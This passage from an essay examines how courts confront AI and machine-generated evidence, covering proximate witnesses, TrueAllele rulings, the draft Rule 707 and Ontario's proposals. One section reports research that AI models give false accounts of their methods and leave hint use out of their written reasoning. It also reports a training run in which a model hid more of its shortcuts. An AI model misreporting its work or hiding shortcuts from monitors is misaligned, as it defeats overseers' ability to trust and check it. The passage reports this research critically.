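| Laboratory head | Usually none in this case | Procedures and past failures | Broad but not detailed | The whole laboratory |

The reviewer is the best person for the accused to question, mainly because the reviewer is the only candidate who could have stopped this particular result from leaving the laboratory. The signer is the worst choice, although a signature on the report may make the problem look solved. A lawyer could expose a signature given without a real review by asking how long the review took, what data the signer opened, and when the signer last rejected a result.

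Some disputes would need another witness as well. The maintainer might be the only person who knows that a robot jammed that morning, and the developer might be the only one who can defend an assumption in the software. The right witness therefore depends partly on what the defendant disputes, a factor that Coleman's principles do not include.

Coleman's suggestions for a usual witness fit the principles less well. For automated DNA analysis, Coleman suggests the person responsible for the laboratory process, the laboratory head, or someone in a supervisory or quality control role. A court that accepted the laboratory head by default would get a witness who was responsible for the analysis but not involved in it, much like the professional witness Coleman wants to avoid.

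### Whether a human witness respects the accused

So far the case for a human witness has been that questioning may reveal errors. Coleman argues that the prosecution would have to produce one even if machines never made errors, because confrontation also protects the defendant's dignity. Giving the defence access to the code would therefore not be enough.

The argument starts from the claim that dignity is one of the purposes of confrontation. In *Coy v. Iowa* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that "something deep in human nature" regards a face-to-face meeting as essential to a fair trial. *Crawford* also kept the right for statements that a judge considers reliable, which suggests that reliability is not all that matters. These cases are consistent with the claim about dignity but do not establish it. *Crawford* has a simpler explanation, which is that judges can be wrong about which statements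 are reliable, so they should not skip cross-examination because they feel sure a statement is reliable.

Coleman concedes that the idea is "ill-defined", even though Supreme Court justices have invoked it in more than 900 opinions. Coleman mainly uses it to mean the inherent worth of each person, which Immanuel Kant expressed by saying that people are ends and not merely means.

Coleman infers from this that a human must face the accused. Someone who must make an accusation in person acknowledges the defendant as a human being, and the defendant takes part in the trial instead of being processed by it. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky finds the link between automation and indignity "anachronistic". Some defendants might find it more humiliating to face a person than to examine a program. Coleman would let them choose, since a defendant can waive the right.

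A harder objection is that the judge, the jurors and the prosecutor are humans who already acknowledge the defendant, and the prosecutor makes the accusation to the defendant's face. If a human presence were enough, no further witness would be necessary. Coleman needs the witness to contribute something that the prosecutor does not, most obviously personal support for the claim that the samples match.

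The weakest part of the argument is that one person may stand in for the accuser. Walter Raleigh demanded to face Lord Cobham himself, not an official who could describe how Cobham's statement was taken down. In Coleman's preferred view, the machine makes the assertion and the human testifies on its behalf, so the defendant never faces the accuser. Coleman replies that lawyers can push the witness to "assert the accusation or disavow it" in front of the defendant, and a witness who asserts it becomes an accuser in the ordinary sense.

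That reply works for a reviewer who examined the data and could have rejected the match. It is much less convincing for a witness who cannot explain the output. If the witness says, "I don't know why the system matched you, but it is usually right," the defendant has a human to question but learns only that the witness trusts the machine. Coleman quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that dignity includes being able to give an account of oneself that others must pay attention to. A defendant might explain that the laboratory had tested a relative's sample the same day. A witness who cannot say whether this could have affected the result can listen politely but cannot take the explanation seriously in the way Waldron describes.

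If dignity is the reason for requiring a human, then knowledge must be a minimum requirement, not just one factor among four. Coleman allows courts to require this but does not oblige them to. The witness need not understand every calculation, but should at least be able to explain what the result means, what could make it wrong, and what they did to rule that out.

### When the witness does not know

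Coleman also argues that even when a court accepts that a proximate witness cannot answer some questions, the defendant "might still derive some value" from making the witness admit this in front of the jury.

In *Holt*, the reviewer had to admit that several things could have gone wrong with the blood and that he had checked for none of them. This gave jurors a reason to doubt the 0.15 figure that they would not have found on the printout. Such an admission can also keep a witness from sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

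But this reply would also justify the surrogate testimony in *Bullcoming*, which the Supreme Court held was not enough even though the defence could have made the witness admit that he had not watched the test. If admissions of ignorance were an adequate form of confrontation, the least informed witness would provide the most of it. Jurors also learn from such an admission only that the feared error, such as clotting in the blood, might have occurred, not whether it did.

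A human witness may also make people trust a system more than they should. Coleman cites a survey by Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, who found that people saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human was involved, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. Coleman treats this as a reason for human confrontation, because people who trust the courts are more willing to obey the law. But the finding also supports Roth's warning about a "veneer of scrutiny".

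### The company's designated witness

US civil courts already have a way to question an organisation when no single person in it has all the information. Under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party to a lawsuit can demand testimony from a company or government agency before trial. The party lists the topics, and the organisation chooses one or more people to testify on its behalf.

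Coleman mentions the rule only to say that a proximate witness should not resemble a "detached or poorly informed" corporate representative. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule deals with ignorance more directly than Coleman's proposal does. The representatives must testify about whatever is "known or reasonably available to the organization", not just what they personally remember, so the organisation has to prepare them by having them read files and talk to colleagues. If a representative of the DNA laboratory could not say whether a robot had jammed, the laboratory could not excuse this by pointing out that the maintenance staff knew.

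In other respects, Coleman's proposal protects the questioner better. A company can choose a representative who had nothing to do with the events, but under the proposal a judge would compare the proposed proximate witness with the other candidates and could exclude the evidence if none was adequate. The witness would also have to answer questions in front of the jury, while a corporate representative usually answers them in a lawyer's office.

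A criminal court could not simply adopt the civil duty to prepare. In a civil case, the opposing party questions the corporate representative and may use the answers against the company, whereas in a criminal trial the prosecution would offer the laboratory's answers against the defendant. If the maintainer wrote a statement for the trial that the robot had worked normally, and the representative repeated it to the jury, the representative would be doing what Longoni did with Rast's notes. Preparation can help a witness explain general procedures, but a prepared witness cannot replace the maintainer on a disputed fact about the run. The prosecution would have to call the maintainer as well, or have the witness watch a new test.

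## Testing the machine instead of questioning a person

Many questions about an automated result concern how well the system works in general. A witness can answer them only by reporting what records and tests show, so some scholars of evidence law propose giving defendants the records and letting them test the system themselves.

### Evidence from a process

In *Beyond the Witness*, Cheng and Nunn (2019) explain the idea with the example of a defective chair. If a craftsman made the chair, a court should hear from the craftsman, who chose the materials and the design and probably wrote little down. If a factory made it, the design, the quality checks and the company's policies usually matter more than any one worker. An employee could describe the policies in court, but the policies themselves are better evidence.

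Cheng and Nunn call evidence "person-based" if its reliability depends on someone's individual judgement, and "process-based" if it depends on a standardised procedure, even when people carry out some of the steps. An examiner who looks at two hairs under a microscope and declares a match has made a judgement, so the defendant should be able to question the examiner. But suppose an analyst only sequences DNA from a hair, without knowing who the suspect is, and a computer declares the match using preset cut-offs. Cheng and Nunn argue that the process is then the accuser. Questioning the analyst would achieve little, because an analyst who handles many samples will not remember this one.

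Defendants would instead get what Cheng and Nunn call enhanced discovery. The laboratory would hand over its calibration results, operating procedures and performance reviews. The defence could also run known samples through the machine, or send the laboratory disguised samples to check its results. Jurors would consider whether anyone had tested the process and measured its error rate, whether outsiders could examine it, and whether it followed objective standards.

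A certificate is a poor substitute for this kind of scrutiny. In one of Cheng and Nunn's examples, a woman claims that the defendant's actions forced her to use extra electricity for three weeks, and compares her bill with last year's to prove it. The electric company can certify the bill, but the comparison is misleading if the company changed its practices between the two bills.

Cheng and Nunn would let courts skip enhanced discovery for some processes, such as those of a machine that a government agency has certified. In a criminal case, that exception could remove much of the benefit of enhanced discovery, because certification covers a type of machine but the defendant may be disputing a single run.

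### Roth's reply and safeguards

In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to Cheng and Nunn, Roth agrees that courts rely too heavily on witnesses but rejects their division of evidence into two kinds. Cheng and Nunn class the private laboratory's DNA profile in *Williams* as process-based, but Roth points out that such a profile depends on machines, written rules for telling genetic signal from noise, and analysts' decisions about when to override those rules. The certificate in *Melendez-Diaz* likewise combined a machine's result with a chemist's sworn assurance that the machine was clean and calibrated. Roth accepts that the chemist would not remember the test months later, but concludes only that cross-examination is the wrong way to check the assurance, and that logs of maintenance and contamination would work better.

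Ordinary witnesses also depend on processes. When an eyewitness picks a suspect from a set of photographs, jurors may learn more from a video of the procedure than from the questioning of a witness who is sincere but mistaken. Roth would therefore ask, for any evidence, what information the jury needs to judge it. This is better than sorting evidence into types, because a court that has labelled a result "process-based" may excuse the analyst before anyone knows which part of the work is in dispute. Roth's *What Machines Can Teach Us about "Confrontation"* (2022) extends the argument to the constitutional right of confrontation, which it reads as covering the government's proof "whatever its form".

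Roth proposes safeguards that would start before any particular case. Independent experts would test forensic software against the software industry's own standards, and public committees could set important assumptions, such as how uncertain a DNA result must be before a program reports it as inconclusive. Before trial, the defence could run the program with different assumptions, and prosecutors would disclose its earlier results for the same sample, much as they must already disclose certain earlier statements by human witnesses. At trial, the judge could warn jurors about known weaknesses or require a confirming result from a second program. Roth notes that requiring confirmation would have ended the Potsdam murder case before trial, because the two programs gave conflicting results about Nick Hillary.

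In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth argues that courts should sometimes exclude a program's result when relevant validation studies are lacking. Roth does not want courts to exclude every complex or secret program, since some are quite accurate. A draft federal rule, Rule 707, would similarly apply a reliability test to some machine evidence.

Validation is especially limited for DNA software. A laboratory can test an alcohol measurement on a sample of known concentration, but no DNA sample has a known correct likelihood ratio, because the ratio expresses uncertainty and depends on assumptions. Tests can show how often a program wrongly links someone to a mixture of DNA, but they cannot easily show whether a reported ratio of 10 trillion is ten times too high. Roth also warns that validation studies often use easier samples than real casework, where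 laboratories use software for mixtures that people find too hard to interpret.

### What different tests can expose

In 2019, Pennsylvania prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots with microphones, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired a gun twice. Weeden objected that he could not confront the report. An appeals court replied that nobody could cross-examine its author, because a computer had generated it. Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, argues that Weeden could have learned much from the system's error rates. One Massachusetts police station had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time.

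Welton argues that the best way to challenge a machine depends on how it works. Live testimony is most useful when people have made choices that the output does not show. An officer can explain why they changed the lighting in a photograph before running a facial recognition search, or why they chose a particular match threshold, but not why the software ranked one face above another. A programmer may be able to explain more of a complicated program than an outside expert could discover in a reasonable time. Welton thinks courts exaggerate the difficulty of finding the right programmer, since software companies normally record who wrote each line, although the last person to edit a line may only have added a space.

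Reading a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, can reveal mistakes, hidden thresholds and differences between what the program does and what its makers say it does. Roth describes an expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine, and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which the expert believed could affect a reading. A New Jersey court still allowed the readings as evidence, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had caused a false reading. The state's supreme court did require changes to the program.

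Code reveals much less about a system that has learned from examples. Facial recognition is less accurate for Black and Asian faces because white faces are over-represented in the training pictures, and no line of code instructs the system to treat faces differently by race. Reading code is also expensive. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and Welton cites a defendant who needed $15,000 to have them reviewed.

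Wider discovery suits learned systems better, because error rates and training data can reveal weaknesses even if nobody can explain the system's reasoning. It can also uncover results that prosecutors left out. In one New York case, they disclosed the top 13 possible matches from a facial recognition search but not the other 230. But a low overall error rate can hide a high rate for one group of people, and measuring any rate usually requires knowing the correct answers. If the people who label test pictures for a drowsy-driver detector miss the less obvious cases, the detector can miss them too and still appear accurate.

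The defence can also run the system on inputs it chooses, which Welton calls tinkering. This resembles putting hypothetical questions to an expert. A lawyer might test whether a drowsiness detector mistakes the jolt of a pothole for a driver falling asleep. Repeating the original test can reveal a worn sensor if the result changes. But tinkering does not explain why an output changed, nobody can try every input, and some inputs, such as the sounds in a street on a particular night, no longer exist. Access may also be limited. According to Roth, TrueAllele's maker lets defendants use the program for a limited time without giving them the code, and some companies have in effect refused research licences to academics.

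All these tests leave the work to the defence, and none of them requires anyone to respond to the results. If the defence finds that a DNA match disappears when the analyst changes one setting, someone still has to justify the original setting or withdraw the match. Coleman objects on grounds of dignity that access to code cannot replace a person.

### The code or its developer

Two state courts have reached different conclusions about TrueAllele, one of the two programs in the Potsdam case. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) describes the first case, in which Corey Pickett and an accomplice allegedly fired into a crowd in New Jersey in 2017, killing one person and wounding another. Police found a revolver and a ski mask with DNA that was unsuitable for traditional analysis. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele,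 used the program to link the samples to Pickett.

Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, before a *Frye* hearing, at which a judge decides whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. The trial court refused, but in February 2021 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, sided with Pickett in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. It held that defendants who show a particular need for a new DNA program's code may have access to it under a court order that protects the company's secrets. Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes Judge Fasciale's observation that "software is not immune from error". The Cyberlaw Clinic, which had argued for the same position in a brief to the court, welcomed the decision in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The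 court sent the case back so that an independent expert could examine TrueAllele, and did not itself find anything wrong with the program.

Prosecutors think such reviews are largely unnecessary. In a later case about STRmix, the State of New Jersey argued that the large number of tests on samples with known answers "truly speaks for itself", and complained that most of the defence's experts had never tried the program. Those tests are good evidence that STRmix usually includes and excludes the right people, but weaker evidence about the exact size of a likelihood ratio, for the reason Roth gives. They could also miss a rare coding error that affects only samples unlike those tested.

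In New York, John Wakefield also asked for TrueAllele's code. The New York Law Journal's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022) reports that the trial judge refused, ruling that the code was not a witness and that Wakefield could cross-examine Mark Perlin, the program's developer. Perlin testified, and the jury convicted Wakefield of murder and robbery. Welton quotes an intermediate appeals court as calling the program's creator "the declarant in the epistemological, existential and legal sense".

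New York's highest court upheld Wakefield's conviction in April 2022. In *People v Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) wrote that the trial judge had not abused his discretion in accepting TrueAllele's method after a *Frye* hearing, and that Wakefield had no right to the program's code, either for that hearing or to confront the witnesses against him. According to New York Appellate Digest (2022), a concurring opinion suggested that a future defendant might see the code under a protective order. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wakefield's lawyer, Hug (2022), asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the right of confrontation requires disclosure of such code, a question the Court has not settled.

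Perlin was probably the best-informed witness on how TrueAllele is supposed to work. But a developer can sincerely describe a method without knowing that the code departs from it, and Perlin's company also sells the program. A code reviewer could find such a mistake but might not know why Perlin chose a particular assumption or whether it suited Wakefield's sample. The two rulings therefore let the defendants investigate different questions, and someone who doubts both the method and the code needs to question the developer and examine the code.

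### Asking a language model about its own claim

Before language models could hold a useful conversation, Roth suggested that courts might one day question machines that can answer. Lawyers could ask a machine to clear up an ambiguity, put hypotheticals to it or press it on an inconsistency. Roth thought that watching the machine's demeanour would add nothing "unless a robot were programmed to sweat", and that an oath would add nothing either.

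If a language model drafts a forensic report, a lawyer can now ask it why it wrote "match". The model will probably give a fluent reply, but that reply is evidence of how the model reached its conclusion only if the reply depends on what the model did.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets out this requirement for a different kind of self-report, statements by language models about whether they are conscious. Such a statement is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the system that produces it and the state it reports helped cause it. A person's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain because the rain helped cause the remark.

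Šekrst traced where the models' statements came from in Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers had published versions from many stages of training. The usual denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge collections of text that the models learned from first, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers later chose to teach a model to behave as an assistant. A trained model's statements about itself also changed with the wording of the question, and changed more when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks who is speaking. Neither a denial nor a claim of consciousness met both conditions.

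These were small models, with at most 1.4 billion adjustable values, and Šekrst did not study explanations of ordinary answers. But the requirement about causes applies to those explanations too, and other researchers have tested it directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

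Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

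Training can make this worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Written reasoning is still worth reading because a model sometimes reveals a shortcut there, but if it mentions none, that is only weak evidence that it took none.

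A lawyer can often avoid the problem by asking which data show that the samples match, rather than why the model wrote that they do. Somebody can check the data without trusting the model. The model that added 36 and 59 gave a false account of its method, but anyone can do the sum and get 95. In the same way, an analyst can compare the two DNA profiles, look up the laboratory's threshold for a match and check whether the control samples were clean. If the data support the match, it matters little that the model's account of itself was wrong. But the model's explanation for citing a record can't support the claim if that record doesn't exist.

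It is also better to test a hypothetical than to ask the model about it. For example, the defence can give the model a file with a contaminated control sample and see what it writes, instead of asking what it would have written in that case.

### A claim that a computer could check

In November 2026, mathematicians settled the Riemann hypothesis without having to question the AI system that had helped to prove it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. For a complex number *s* whose real part is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

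Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and released it on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so questioning him about each step might not have achieved much. It was also unnecessary, because Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports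 further computer checks, which also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and what the proof has already established. The check does not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the step, whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed, or how convincing the explanation for the step is.

The check establishes that the proof proves its final formal statement. People still have to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone had defined the zeta function only for numbers with a real part greater than 1, where it has no zeros. The statement "every zero has a real part of 1/2" would then be true because there would be no zeros. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and the actual hypothesis would remain open. Readers therefore have to examine the definitions and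 check that the proof does not rely on extra assumptions. That takes mathematical judgement, but they can do it without reading 17 million lines.

Few disputed claims are like the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians agree on its precise meaning, although no one has proved it, and its truth does not depend on any event. But people can reasonably disagree about what it means to say that a suspect "appeared nervous", and no set of axioms determines whether the suspect did.

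A DNA match is partly a calculation, so engineers could in principle prove that a program carries out the calculation its designers specified. The proof would not show that the designers' assumptions about DNA were right, or that the swab came from the crime scene. Those are questions about the world, and answering them takes experiments, records made at the time, or testimony from someone who handled the swab.

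## What must be shown before a court hears AI output

A judge can rarely check an AI system's output the way the program Lean checks a mathematical proof, so courts require a foundation, which is what a party must show before a court will consider a piece of evidence. For AI output, the foundation could be testimony from someone who understands the system, or the results of tests on it. A court could also require no foundation until the other side gives a reason to doubt the output, which is how English courts came to treat computer evidence.

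### The person who pressed the button

Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert in US federal court must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on enough facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI system to reach a conclusion, the judge must also consider the system's reliability.

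A party may be able to avoid this test by leaving out the expert. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A witness presents a facial recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the witness gives no expert opinion. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces a more extreme example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

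The hearsay rule is unlikely to help, because courts generally hold that a machine's output is not a person's statement. Furman's committee adds that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

A live witness may be unnecessary. Under Rule 902(13), in force since 2017, a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces an accurate result. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

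Such a certificate only authenticates the record, which requires no more than enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record genuine. A certificate could establish that a facial recognition program produced a printout from a certain photograph, but the program might still have identified the wrong person. In its note to Rule 902(13), the committee wrote that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". But the opponent has to make that objection, often without knowing much about the system.

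Rule 901(b)(9) could cause similar confusion. It lets a party authenticate output by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". This requirement sounds like a test of reliability but has the same low standard of proof. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for removing the rule, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

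### The August 2025 draft

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap and published a two-sentence draft for comment in August 2025. The first sentence covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The second sentence exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

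The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Even supporters were tentative. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* quotes Furman as saying, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved".

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the College endorsed the rule because AI output often functions as expert testimony. At a hearing in January, however, plaintiffs' class-action lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers both objected, which Above the Law presented as a rare agreement.

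Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that it included technology that is not AI. Read literally, the phrase could cover a fax or an email. Others found "simple scientific instruments" too vague. A breath-test machine, for example, looks simple to the officer who uses it, but it has a disputed ratio built into it.

The Washington Legal Foundation also warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics feared that it would give lawyers a way to present AI output without an expert. Roth, who has advised the committee on the rule, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right that a new test cannot make inadmissible evidence admissible. But lawyers who had never thought of leaving out the expert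 might do so once a rule described how.

Some critics wanted separate standards for machines. One objected, in a submission in a hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. But separate standards would subject the same output to one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did, so a party could choose the easier test.

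The Department of Justice preferred no rule. It told the committee that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how lawyers present evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, answered that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, whose software copies the contents of phones. An exact copy of a phone may need no expert, but Owens thought an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships between people does an expert's work. Roth pointed out that a judge could now admit that tool's conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

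### An expert or a validation study

In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts. One would always require an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. A stricter one would also require the expert to testify at trial. The committee preferred a compromise, under which a party must ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

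The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated evidence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also exempts facts beyond reasonable dispute, such as the distance between two towns on Google Maps.

People who would always require an expert can point out that a validation study does not show whether its results apply to the case at hand. Suppose researchers tested a facial recognition program on passport photographs, and the police used it on a dim image from a car park. The study may report a very low error rate, but a judge without technical training may not know how much the lighting matters. An expert could explain this to the judge, and the other side could ask the expert why nobody had tested the program on dim images.

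Those who think validation can suffice argue that an "expert-only" rule is unnecessarily strict and may become outdated. One argument for relaxing the rule is that an independent study that tests a system on thousands of questions with known answers may be stronger evidence than the assurances of an expert who works for the developer. Some have also suggested that AI systems might one day be "self-validating". That is a poor reason to relax the rule if it means that a system checks its own output, because a fault could affect both the output and the check.

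The two sides are closer than they appear, because experts cannot fully explain many AI systems. In its note to the redraft, the committee acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain how a system reached its result, and advises judges to exclude most such output. But a party could overcome the problem if an expert described how developers trained the system and showed, using validation studies, that it rarely errs. The rule ordinarily requires the expert to explain how the system produced the output, which this expert cannot do. The studies supply most of the reason to believe the output, and the expert mainly answers questions about them.

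The committee therefore lists several things for judges to examine besides the expert's explanation:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether outsiders have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have real access to it
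- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works

This list is more demanding than a certificate under Rule 902(13), and it would give an opponent specific questions to ask. The definition of AI may still cause disputes. It covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set, and lawyers could argue about whether a program that calculates a DNA likelihood ratio makes a prediction. The Justice Department objected that many technologies already common in court combine AI with other methods.

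### Output that jurors cannot question

Under the compromise, an expert may have to satisfy the judge but need not appear before the jury. Roth assumed that the word "provide" was chosen deliberately so that the expert could sometimes submit a written statement instead of testifying. The person who answers for a system might then do so in writing, months before the trial, and the jurors might see only the output.

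The committee observed in its note that jurors can weigh a human expert's testimony after cross-examination, but that it may be harder for an opponent to attack AI output. An opponent could offer contrary data or call another expert. It could also show that the system had contradicted itself, for example that a language model gave different answers when someone repeated the same question, much as lawyers confront witnesses with their earlier statements. "But in the end", the committee wrote, "the inability to cross-examine is a concern."

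Its remedy was to have judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a warning might stop jurors from trusting a machine blindly. But a judge would give the same warning about good and bad systems, so it does not help jurors tell which kind they have.

The stricter redraft, which would require an expert to testify at trial, would help more. But it would also make Rule 707 largely redundant, because testifying experts must already satisfy Rule 702. In criminal cases, the right of confrontation may require a witness regardless of Rule 707.

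### After October 2026

The committee agreed unanimously to discuss the compromise with AI specialists and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, described the October symposium in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* as a chance to decide whether the rule was necessary at all.

The project has since lost momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes this to worries about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. It reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin had already written that the proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the 2025 draft, but the committee kept a redraft under study.

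Delay matters because federal rules take years to change. In May, Furman told the committee that even a draft published that summer could not take effect until December 2028. In the meantime, the witness who ran the AI system can still present its answer, unless the opponent objects and the judge decides to require more.

### Ontario and the problem of prompts

Ontario's proposed rules for civil cases leave more to the judge. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a judge could order a party relying on acknowledged AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to supply evidence that the system is valid and reliable. The committee that drafted the rules, chaired by appeal judge Peter Lauwers, was particularly concerned about training data that leave out part of the relevant population,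 and about discrimination that Ontario's human rights law prohibits.

As Wilbur describes it, the proposal places the duty to answer on the party rather than on a particular witness. This suits a civil dispute in which a company has the records and can choose who explains them. It also makes disclosure depend on a judge's order, and an opponent who knows nothing about the system may not know what to request.

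The wording of a prompt can affect an AI system's answer, a problem American lawyers have discussed less. Lauwers imagines asking a system to compare an employee's productivity with that of their colleagues. If asked instead about the employee's *lack* of productivity, the system may give a materially different answer from the same records. The second prompt works like a leading question to a witness, but the judge or jury would normally hear a leading question asked in court and may not see the prompt.

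A party's prompts can reveal its legal strategy, and they may be covered by solicitor-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Lauwers's committee therefore decided against an automatic right to see them. A party can choose whether to disclose its prompts, but Lauwers warns that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence", because a prompt may have distorted the output too much for a court to rely on it.

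This is a reasonable compromise, since privilege justifies letting a party keep a document private but not letting it use the document's results as evidence. But seeing the final prompt may not be enough. A party could try twenty prompts and submit only the most favourable answer, and the prompt it disclosed might look neutral, so a court would also need to know about the other nineteen.

Prompts also change what the user can usefully tell a court. A technician who runs a facial recognition search may know nothing that would help a court judge the match, but someone who has questioned a language model knows what they asked, what documents they gave it, and which answers they threw away. A judge could ask about this under Rule 707 when considering whether the inputs were adequate. An expert on the model would not know it, so their testimony alone would leave out the most important information.

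Ontario's second rule covers AI material that a party does not acknowledge, including deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look genuine. Once a court finds that a party has offered such material, it would presume the material inadmissible. The US committee's working draft on the same problem, Rule 901(c), would first require an opponent to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fake. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

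The American draft rule would give less weight to a human witness's assurance. At present, testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough for the jury to see it. The committee noted that such a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a genuine video. OpenAI has warned that courts may have no reliable way to detect deepfakes, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, and the committee has not yet proposed the rule.

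Lauwers's committee consulted the profession, heavily revised its proposals, and sent them to Ontario's attorney general. In early November 2026, Lauwers expected revised text later that month.

### The English presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party relying on any computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Someone in a responsible position could certify this in writing.

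The requirement could be easier to meet than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that prosecutors did not need a computer expert and let a store detective who knew how the shop's tills operated vouch for them. The requirement was harder to meet when a printout came from someone else's computer, because the person who received it could not say whether that computer had worked. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended abolishing section 69, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data.

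Parliament repealed the section with effect from April 2000. This left courts with an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. If the accused produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the machine was reliable.

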